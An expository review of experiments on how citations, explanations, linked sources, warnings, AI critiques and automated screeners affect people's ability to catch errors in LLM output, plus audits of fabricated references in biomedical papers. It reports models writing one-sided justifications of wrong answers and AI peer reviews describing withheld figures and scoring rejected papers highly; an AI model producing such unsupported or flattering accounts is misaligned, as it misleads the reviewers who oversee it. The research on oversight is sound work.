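*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. The researchers recruited 303 people online, and each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. GPT-4 wrote the answers, the researchers cut them to three sentences each, and participants rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

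The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Participants with citations saw either relevant or random ones. The relevant ones were the top Google results for the text of the answer, so GPT-4 had not used them to write it. The random ones came from other participants' questions. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it.

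| Citations per answer | Mean trust (1–10) | Standard deviation | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 2.46 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 2.26 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 2.22 | 1,017 |

One citation raised readers' trust by 0.37 points and five citations raised it by 0.44, both less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between one and five citations was not significant.

The relevance of the citations also affected trust. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. This implies that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points, which is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that trust rose even when citations were random. The researchers report no test comparing all the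 answers with random citations to those with none, and a difference of 0.13 could easily be chance when each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09.

Even those standard errors are probably too small, because the analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent. Each participant gave about ten ratings, and some people rate everything highly. If the correlation between one person's ratings were 0.3, the true standard errors would be nearly twice as large. The overall effect of citations would still be significant, but the difference between relevant and random citations would not.

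### Whether checking lowers trust

Participants seldom checked citations. They moved the mouse over one on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8 percent), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42 percent) did so at least once. Among people shown five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 shown one. Some of that difference may be accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five numbers than a single number. Checking in this experiment also revealed only a web address, which is little more than the first step towards catching an error.

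People who checked an answer tended to trust it less. Each extra point of trust went with 0.058 fewer checks, a small but statistically significant relationship. Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, which suggests that checking caused the decrease. But participants chose when to check, so they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. A strange answer could also have led people both to check it and to trust it less.

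The researchers' theory suggests that participants checked citations because they already doubted the answer. It draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. Another of their results fits this theory. Checking a random citation did not noticeably lower a participant's trust in the next three answers, though it might have if the irrelevant address had been an unpleasant surprise. However, this doesn't rule out surprise, because a reader can trust one answer less without trusting the chatbot less.

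Researchers could separate the explanations by requiring a randomly chosen half of participants to open the sources. If checking lowers trust because of what people find, the requirement should lower trust much more for answers with random citations than for answers with relevant ones.

### Invented links and highlighted uncertainty

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested flawed citations more directly. They used a representative US sample and preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before collecting data. Reference links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were incorrect or invented. This is better evidence than the random citations provide that a citation can raise trust merely by suggesting that someone checked the claim.

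The researchers also tested highlighting that showed how confident the model was in its statements. Both high-confidence and low-confidence highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the information. The highlighting seems to have made people more suspicious in general, whereas a useful warning would lower trust mainly in the doubtful statements.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with colour-coded highlighting. People who used AI search to make decisions relied too much on its incorrect answers, and highlighting helped them notice the errors and decide more accurately. The two results are compatible because one experiment measured trust and the other measured decisions. The details of the highlighting may also have mattered.

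### Sources that reduced reliance on wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people adopted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with sources. In their preregistered experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with the help of a fictitious AI system called "Theta". Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know how many. Half of all the answers came with an explanation and half with three clickable sources, in every combination.

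In the next table, disagreeing with a wrong answer counts as a catch, and disagreeing with a correct one counts as a false flag. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates.

| What participants saw | Catch rate | False-flag rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 22% | 33% | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Answer and explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Answer and sources | 32% | 27% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
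| Answer, explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Sensitivity is negative without sources because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so participants' own hunches tended to favour the wrong answer. Sources made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made them more willing to accept whatever Theta answered. With both sources and explanations, participants did barely better than chance.

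Explanations had this effect even though three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants could have rejected those three answers without opening a source. For example, the answer to a question about Brazil's share of South America's population was yes, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, which put the share at about half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent.

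Participants opened at least one source on 318 of the 1,232 occasions when sources were available. When the answer they were shown was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time if they opened a source and 24.2 percent if they left the sources closed. When the answer shown was correct, the figures were 81.7 and 74.8 percent. They spent about a minute longer on questions where they opened a source (2.11 minutes against 1.08).

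People who click may be more careful to begin with, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. Even among those who opened a source for a wrong answer, 63 percent adopted the answer. They may have skimmed the page, missed the relevant figure or opened the least helpful of the three sources. If everyone had clicked and caught errors as often as the people who chose to click, the catch rate would have risen only from about 27 to 37 percent.

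In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant first accepted its answer, then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. Participants checked sources 30 times in all, and in four of those cases they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

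### How trust and error detection can both rise

In the Theta experiment, sources reduced trust in wrong answers by one measure and increased it by others. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. But participants rated the same wrong answers as better justified when they had sources (3.90 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale), and were more confident in their own final answers (5.43 against 4.92). If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that sources make wrong answers more convincing.

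This can happen because an average combines some readers who open a source and reject the answer with many others who see the links and feel reassured. A trust scale also doesn't measure whether the trust is deserved. In the random-citation experiment, nobody recorded which answers were correct, so a higher rating may have been a mistake or a fair judgment of a good answer.

The tasks also differ in how much a reader gains by opening the source. In the Theta experiment, all the sources were real and relevant, and most were accurate. A reader can check Brazil's population within a minute by opening a page about it, but a random link doesn't help, and an invented one may not open. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might make wrong answers look more trustworthy.

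Onweller and colleagues found that most links in AI-drafted reports lead to a relevant page, but the page often doesn't support the claim. Opening it helps only a reader who compares the page closely with the claim. Sources therefore probably help reviewers of these reports less than they helped participants in the Theta experiment.

### How often readers open citations

The share of readers who open a citation depends heavily on the setting.

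| Setting | What counted as opening | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google searches with an AI answer | Visiting a cited page | About 1% of visits |
| Random-citation experiment | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Theta experiment | Clicking a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Thinking aloud with ChatGPT | Checking a source | 63.8% of occasions with sources |

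In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025, including about 69,000 different Google searches. Users clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI answer and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of the pages with an AI answer and 16 percent of the others.

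The 1 percent figure is approximate. Chapekis and colleagues collected the result pages in April, so a page may not have matched what the user saw in March, and they counted only the first three sources of each answer. Neither problem is likely to hide many clicks. Click rates are also low outside AI text. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues found that readers click a reference about once in every 300 page views.

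None of these participants was responsible for approving a document, so a conscientious reviewer would probably open more sources than they did. Those who thought aloud may have checked so often because a researcher was watching them. A reviewer whose checks aren't recorded may check less often.

The effort of checking citations also discourages readers from doing it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a median of eight references per answer in 7,583 of Google's AI answers. If each reference took a minute to check, the extra time spent per question in the Theta experiment, checking all eight would take about eight minutes. The answers to medical questions averaged 283 words, which most people can read in a minute or two. Readers can avoid some of this work if the evidence appears next to the text. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who saw web search results alongside hallucinated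 content rated the content as less accurate than people who saw no search results.

### Preference for heavily cited answers

If readers reward citations without opening them, developers have little reason to check that the sources support the text. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found an early sign of this problem in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They asked people to judge the answers of four AI search engines and measured *citation precision*, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. The engines whose answers people found more useful tended to have lower precision.

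Readers may not have been misled, though. Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that some engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, which would make their citations accurate but their answers less helpful. Four engines are also too few to establish a general pattern.

*Search Arena* (2025) provides much more data. Its users put a question to two AI search systems and could vote for the better answer. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that the collection has about 24,000 conversations from March to May 2025, roughly half of them with votes. It also reports that the answers contain 366,087 citations, or about 15 per conversation. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. Claims with a supporting citation increased preference by almost the same amount as claims with an irrelevant one (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), and the number of claims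 that the cited page contradicted had no significant effect.

We would expect this pattern if voters rarely opened the sources. Many of the irrelevant citations would also have been hard to spot, because the cited page was related to the topic or the claim differed only subtly from the page's content. Nobody varied the citations while keeping the rest of the answer the same, so voters may have been responding partly to other qualities of heavily cited answers.

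People do not always prefer answers with more citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed human votes in two other collections, ResearchQA and SciArena, and found that people preferred answers with fewer citations in total but a more diverse set of them. In ResearchQA, they were also less likely to choose an answer whose in-text citations did not match its reference list. Readers can spot that kind of error without leaving the answer, but they have to open a source to notice that it doesn't support a claim.

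How often a chatbot cites sources is also a poor guide to whether its answers are correct. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots instructed to cite their sources. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7 percent of answers, but ranked third for accuracy at 93.7 percent. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 percent of answers but ranked fifth, with 85.0 percent correct. The correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which was not significant. With only six chatbots, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

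## Trials of aids that help reviewers find errors

A reviewer with a citation knows which document to open but still has to find the right passage and compare it with the claim. Software can do part of that work by retrieving likely passages, linking phrases to their sources, explaining why a statement is right or wrong, or flagging statements that look doubtful. These aids usually save time, but some also make people less willing to object, and the extra errors that get through can outweigh the time saved.

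### Full documents, retrieved passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support in an experiment with 162 US adults recruited online. Participants judged whether an AI system had correctly extracted information from three news articles about threatened animals. They checked five entries per article, including the location of the study, the main finding and the recommended actions.

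The language model that extracted the facts, GPT-OSS-20B, made no mistakes on these articles, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers too. They edited these to match the correct ones in format and detail. On average, 30 percent of the answers participants saw were wrong. One article reported that leaving food out for predators cut their raids on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53 to 22 percent. The wrong version was a 35 percent rise in breeding success and a 70 percent drop in predator sightings.

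Participants were randomly split into three groups of 54. One group had the full article as a searchable PDF, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
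| Confidence in own judgment (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Explanations cut the time per answer by almost half, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). But the group with explanations accepted far more than the 70 percent of answers that were correct, while the group with the full article accepted close to 70 percent.

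### Catch rates behind the accuracy scores

Accuracy and acceptance together are enough to work out the catch rate. If H is the catch rate, F the false-flag rate and 30 percent of answers are wrong, then accuracy A and acceptance P are

A = 0.3H + 0.7(1 − F)

P = 0.3(1 − H) + 0.7(1 − F)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes F and leaves A − P = 0.3(2H − 1), so

H = [(A − P) / 0.3 + 1] / 2

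Similarly, adding the two lines gives F = 1 − (A + P − 0.3) / 1.4. The next table shows the results of applying these formulas to the group averages, along with the sensitivity (d′) and flagging threshold (c) calculated from those results. Irons and colleagues did not publish these figures, which are approximate because they are calculated from averages.

| | Catch rate | False-flag rate | d′ | c |
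|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |

People with explanations caught only about half as many wrong answers as the other groups, but their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones (d′) was nearly the same. The explanations mainly made them less willing to flag answers. Their exact d′ is uncertain because it depends heavily on the very small share of right answers they flagged. If the true share were 4 percent instead of 2, d′ would fall to about 1.5, but c, which measures reluctance to flag, would still be about 1.0.

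This reluctance to flag also explains why accuracy fell by only about five percentage points. Each participant judged 15 answers, of which 4.5 were wrong on average. With the full article, a typical participant caught 3.3 errors and wrongly flagged one correct answer. With an explanation, a typical participant caught 1.8 errors and flagged almost no correct answers. The drop in false flags offset about half of the additional missed errors.

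Accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If only 5 percent of answers were wrong and people still flagged right and wrong answers at the same rates, accuracy would be about 95 percent with explanations and 90 percent with the full article. A company that compared the two tools on accuracy would choose explanations, even though its reviewers would miss more than twice as many errors with them as with the full article.

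Irons and colleagues also analysed judgments of the wrong answers separately, and the groups ranked in the same order as they did by calculated catch rate. The explanation group did significantly worse than both the full-article group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and the passages group, by 1.78. Participants with explanations were still as confident in their judgments as the other participants.

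The way the researchers produced the explanations probably made this effect stronger. They instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent check. Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations, which must have helped participants catch some errors. An explanation from a model instructed to look for problems might have a very different effect.

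The participants were also lay people with little stake in the result, and a professional who has to answer for a dataset might accept less. But the experiment overstates how well all three aids would work in practice. The researchers excluded articles on which a participant had hardly opened the supporting material, and replaced people who did this repeatedly. The catch rates therefore cover only people who used their aid, whereas most readers in ordinary settings never open a source.

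### Answers that combine several parts of a text

The kind of support made little difference for simple answers, such as where a study took place. For answers that summarised or listed material from several parts of an article, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with an explanation. They were also more accurate with the full article than with the three passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08).

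People with explanations accepted many more of these harder answers than the other groups did, while people with passages accepted fewer than those with the full article. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject answers they couldn't confirm. Doing so is sensible for a reviewer, but it will produce false flags whenever the software retrieves the wrong paragraphs.

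These comparisons were exploratory and covered only five types of answer. They matter because a report's conclusions resemble the harder answers. A reviewer can confirm a date from one paragraph, but to decide whether new bed alarms prevented falls, the reviewer must find the line about extra nurses. That line shares no words with the claim, so software that retrieves paragraphs by matching words would probably leave it out.

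### Arguments for and against a claim

Showing people arguments for and against a claim might keep them from accepting a one-sided explanation too readily. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people recruited online. Each judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written from Wikipedia to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation by GPT-3.5, both of these, or a pair of GPT-3.5 arguments for and against the claim.

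GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims. The table shows how often participants judged claims correctly when GPT-3.5's single explanation was right and when it was wrong. The claims are divided the same way for every group, including groups that never saw that explanation.

| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
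| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People were less accurate with a wrong explanation than with no help. When the single explanation was wrong, showing arguments on both sides instead raised accuracy from 35 to 56 percent, but when it was right, doing so lowered accuracy from 87 to 73 percent. If these rates stayed the same, the two-sided version would give better overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than 40 percent of claims. Retrieved paragraphs would do better than a single explanation if the AI were wrong on more than about 30 percent. A reviewer who cares much more about missed errors than about false flags would switch to either one at much lower AI error rates.

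One weakness of two-sided arguments is that a language model can argue well for a falsehood. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument against it correctly ranked him fifth, but the argument for it ranked him third and cited Wikipedia. In about 42 percent of the reasons participants gave, they had chosen the more convincing side. In another 27 percent, they noticed that both arguments supported the same answer, because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the other one. A better model might not give reviewers this clue.

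Adding paragraphs to a wrong explanation helped only a little. People did better with the paragraphs alone (54 against 43 percent), though with 16 people in each group this difference could be chance. Kim and colleagues similarly found that their fictitious assistant's explanations cancelled out much of the benefit of its sources. Extra evidence may not help much once people have read a confident verdict.

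The main drawback of the paragraphs was the time they took. People spent 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs alone and 1.0 minute with an explanation alone. With both, they spent 2.7 minutes, so adding the explanation did not save time. The paragraphs also contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5 percent of the claims.

Si and colleagues asked people to tell true claims from false ones without a fixed record to check them against, whereas participants in the experiment with extracted facts had an article. Even so, in both studies people took longer with retrieved text than with an explanation, but were misled less often when the AI was wrong.

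### Links from phrases to the record

When reviewers are given retrieved passages, they must still work out which words support which claim. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested a more precise aid, software that places an AI summary beside its source and highlights the summary phrases for which it has found support. When the reader hovers over a highlighted phrase, the matching words in the source light up.

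Links from highlighted phrases to the record can reveal two kinds of error. A phrase that contradicts the record may link to the line it conflicts with. An invented detail may have no highlight, which could spare the reader a search through the whole record.

The researchers tested the links with 20 people, many of them from a hospital's patient advisory council. Participants answered questions about medical notes using GPT-4 summaries that contained real errors, and they had links for half of the questions. Each question had five options, and an answer was correct only if the participant selected all the right options and no others, so guessing would succeed about 3 percent of the time.

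| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Minutes per question, summaries with errors | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 75% | 90% |

With links, participants did far better on faulty summaries and answered faster. The difference on verified summaries was not significant. Participants were no more confident with links than without, so they don't seem to have realised how often the summary had misled them.

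Participants answered questions about the patient and did not have to flag errors, so these percentages are not catch rates. The researchers wrote the questions so that anyone who trusted the summary would get them wrong. The experiment was also small, with about 40 answers behind each percentage for the faulty summaries, and the significance test treated answers from the same person as independent.

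The source notes were typically about 300 words, which a person can read in a minute or two. Links might save far more time on a long hospital chart, but the right passage is also harder for software to find there. A missing highlight is informative only if the software rarely fails to find support that exists.

Even on short notes, some of the links were faulty. Clinicians judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Many of the wrong links came from errors in the summary itself, where reviewers most need accurate links. A misleading link, like an irrelevant citation, can make an unsupported phrase look checked.

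Kambhamettu and colleagues also had experts correct summaries and links before use, which took 10 to 25 minutes per summary, or $10 to $25 at the $60 an hour they paid. An expert who makes these corrections has already reviewed the summary, so for most purposes the links have to be useful without correction.

### Warnings

The simplest aid is a line of text telling people that the AI may be wrong. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed each of 419 US adults 18 answers from GPT-3.5. Six were sound, six had small fabrications and six had large ones. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

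The warning lowered people's ratings of the wrong answers but did not significantly change their ratings of the sound ones. This is a better result than Li and Aral got when they highlighted a model's confidence, which made people suspicious in general. The warning did not point to any particular answer, so it may have worked by prompting people to think harder about all of them.

However, the warning's effect differed only slightly between sound and wrong answers, with an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.01, compared with 0.59 for the severity of the fabrication. Participants saw large differences without help, but these could be much more conspicuous than most unsupported conclusions. One fabricated answer, for example, replaced "white" with "a brilliant shade of neon green".

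Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study gave ratings rather than correcting a text, and they had no source to consult. Professional reviewers already know that a draft may contain errors, so they would learn little from a standing warning. The doctors in Recchia and colleagues' study hardly changed how often they agreed with a model after learning that it was usually wrong on such questions.

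### Committing to a judgment first

Another approach is to make people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that interrupt quick acceptance. Of the other two, one made people wait for the AI's suggestion and the other made them request it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation.

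People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction could easily reject the version that helps reviewers catch more errors. The designs also helped less for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

The experiment concerned decisions made with AI advice. The same method is harder to apply to a document, because a reviewer can't form a view of 40 claims before reading them. But she could write down the main conclusion she would draw from the record before opening the draft. This would take much less time than writing a full note first, as the emergency physicians in Seoul did, though it would protect only against errors in the draft's main conclusion.

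### AI-written critiques

Critiques might make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, since explanations that defend an answer make people more accepting of it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques helped them find both naturally occurring errors and flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

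A critique can lower a reviewer's threshold for flagging problems, just as a justification raises it, so a reviewer who finds more flaws does not necessarily have better judgment. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) addressed part of this problem in a study of AI-written code. Its critic models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

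The people in that study therefore helped mainly by removing false criticisms. To do this, they must be able to recognise that a criticism is false, which is easier for code they can run than for a claim about a patient. In Atasoy and colleagues' study, a model flagged possible errors in news summaries that the original annotators had passed. Adjudicators upheld nearly all of these criticisms, some of which may have been false.

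### Planted errors as a safeguard

Researchers plant errors to measure catch rates, but an employer could also plant them to keep reviewers alert. Airport security similarly uses software that projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. This makes targets less rare, which should help counter the prevalence effect.

The miss rates in Wolfe and colleagues' luggage experiment allow a rough estimate of how much planting errors might help document reviewers. If 1,000 statements contained 10 natural errors, adding 100 planted ones would reduce the natural errors missed from three to one or two. But the reviewer would also miss about 16 planted errors, so the report would end up with far more errors than if none had been planted, unless software reliably removed all the planted ones afterwards.

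That risk is serious in police work, where a false sentence left in a report could help convict someone. California requires police to keep the first draft, which would contain the planted sentence. The software would have to label that sentence so that a defence lawyer could tell it from a real error.

Planted errors have to be plausible, such as the wrong door or the wrong order of events, to test whether an officer compared the draft with the recording. An officer can catch an absurd sentence by skimming, so deleting it shows only that someone looked at the page. Plausible errors would also do the most damage if they stayed in.

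An employer could plant errors to get a rough catch rate, but measuring one person's performance takes many of them. If a doctor catches 7 out of 10, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for their true catch rate is 35 to 93 percent. If they catch 70 out of 100, the interval is 60 to 79 percent. A hospital could reach 100 planted errors quickly by pooling its doctors' results, but not by testing each doctor separately.

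### Screening documents by machine

A program can also check every document and send only the suspicious ones to a person. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this on peer reviews, judging each review against the submitted paper. A review counted as faulty if it made a wrong or unsupported claim about the paper. In one example, the reviewer asked why the threshold was 0.5 when the paper had set it at 0.2.

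Two experts read 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and found 20 that contained such claims. Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on the same reviews, including a version of the open model Qwen3-32B that they had trained on artificial errors in reviews from a different conference.

| Detector | Reviews flagged | Correct flags | Faulty reviews missed |
|---|---|---|---|
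| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 272 | 20 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 356 | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 396 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17 | 3 |

The trained detector reduced the number of reviews to check by more than three quarters without missing a known error, but only 7 percent of its flags were correct, mostly because errors were so rare. It wrongly flagged 22 percent of sound reviews, and there were 57 sound reviews for every faulty one. If half of the reviews had been faulty, about 82 percent of the same detector's flags would have been correct.

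However, a higher share of correct flags is possible. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model that the researchers had not trained for the task, made 20 flags, of which 17 were correct. Finding the last three faulty reviews with the trained detector would produce 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each faulty review found. That many false alarms could be acceptable when checking medical notes for dangerous errors, but probably not when checking peer reviews.

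Twenty faulty reviews are too few to be certain that the trained detector has the higher catch rate. The exact 95 percent confidence intervals are 83 to 100 percent for 20 out of 20 and 62 to 97 percent for 17 out of 20. The experts may also have missed some faulty reviews, in which case a few of the flags counted as false alarms were correct and the reported catch rates are too high.

Lin and colleagues propose that a person or a stronger model make the final decision on each flag, but they did not test people in this role. Someone who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too, even if it is correct. If the detector caught every faulty review but the person confirmed only 80 percent of them, the combined catch rate would be 80 percent.

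### Radiologists and a model proofreading the same reports

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, an open language model, with 12 radiologists in China at finding errors in 100 emergency reports. Half of the reports contained planted errors, 64 in all, such as a missing "no" before "fracture", a left finger changed to a right one, and centimetres changed to millimetres. The model checked the reports twice, once with instructions only and once with six example reports as well.

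Each comparison involved a different group of six radiologists. The table gives the catch rate of each individual reader.

| | Comparison without examples | Comparison with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Residents (doctors in training) | 36% and 41% | 52% and 53% |
| Attending radiologists | 66% and 69% | 69% and 70% |
| Senior radiologists | 72% and 73% | 84% and 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 84% |

When given examples, DeepSeek-R1 caught significantly more errors than the residents and about as many as the senior radiologists. The residents missed about half of the errors or more, even though proofreading was their only task. False flags were rare, appearing in 2 to 8 percent of reports for the human readers and 4 or 5 percent for the model.

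Most of these errors were slips that a reader could find by comparing one part of the report with another. Nobody had to check the report against the scan. A report that consistently described a healthy bone as broken would have passed this test.

The model's flags were less accurate on live reports than in the test with examples. It flagged 207 of 800 live reports, and two senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of those, or 56.5 percent, compared with 91.5 percent in the test. Part of the drop is because errors were rarer in the live reports, but the model also raised more false alarms, on about 11 percent of all reports compared with 5 percent in the test. The researchers judged that 17 of the 90 false alarms still pointed to possible improvements, such as a finding that the summary had left out. The share of correct flags doesn't measure how many errors the model missed in the live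 reports.

No radiologist in the study used the model's flags while reading, so the study doesn't show how well a radiologist and the model would perform together. A resident who catches 52 percent of errors and a model that catches 84 percent would together catch about 92 percent if they missed errors independently and the resident read as carefully as she does without the model. If she looks only at what the model flags, they can't catch more than 84 percent.

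### Models that review without checking

A model's catch rate also depends on its instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to ICLR, another AI conference, and had two open models write peer reviews of the papers. The errors included numbers in the abstract that contradicted the results, reversed conclusions, and descriptions that did not match a figure. Alharbi left the evidence against each error in the paper.

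The models caught 12.1 percent of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2 percent when also told to cross-check the abstract, results, tables and figures. Under the ordinary request, neither model caught a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy "degrades" with a larger network when the tables show it improving. The audit has no false-flag rate, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better checking and how much from flagging more problems overall.

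The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are older and weaker than Claude Opus 4.7, and writing a review is a broader task than looking for errors, so the low rates don't contradict the better results on peer reviews and radiology reports. But they show that a fluent AI review is poor evidence that anyone has checked the paper. Both models gave average scores of at least 7 out of 10 even to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. When Alharbi withheld the figures, half of the reviews described them anyway, so a person relying on those reviews would have had to catch unsupported statements in the reviews as well as in the papers.

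## Reports and papers that passed review with unsupported content

Researchers can plant errors in drafts and measure the share that reviewers catch, but that rate covers only the drafts they altered. To study review outside experiments, auditors search published papers, court filings and official reports for errors that reviewers let through. Most look for references to works that do not exist, because software can check titles against a database.

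An audit measures only what remains after review. If a share *e* of the statements in drafts is unsupported and reviewers catch a share *H* of those, the share left in the published text is

r = e × (1 − H)

Auditors can estimate *r*, the share of published statements that are unsupported, but they seldom know *e*, the share in the drafts, because the errors reviewers remove before release are usually not recorded. If 1 percent of published statements are unsupported, the drafts may have had the same 1 percent and reviewers caught nothing, or the drafts may have had 10 percent and reviewers caught nine errors in ten. An audit can therefore show that review failed in particular cases, but not how often it succeeds. A rise in *r* may also reflect worse drafts rather than less careful reviewers.

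### Fabricated references in biomedical papers

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of references in biomedical papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined 2.47 million papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. The papers had 125.6 million references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Of these, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to the cited paper's record.

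CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software checked for fabricated references. The software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the reference. After filters removed likely false alarms from the mismatches, it searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared in none of the four, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

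Topaz and colleagues classified 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated.

| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 51.3 (last quarter) | 56.9 |

News reports often mention a twelvefold rise in fabricated references, which Aaron Tay of Singapore Management University's library explains is the rise in their number per 10,000 papers. The share of papers containing any rose about tenfold. The number of fabricated references grew faster because affected papers also had more of them, averaging about 1.6 each in early 2026 compared with 1.1 in 2023.

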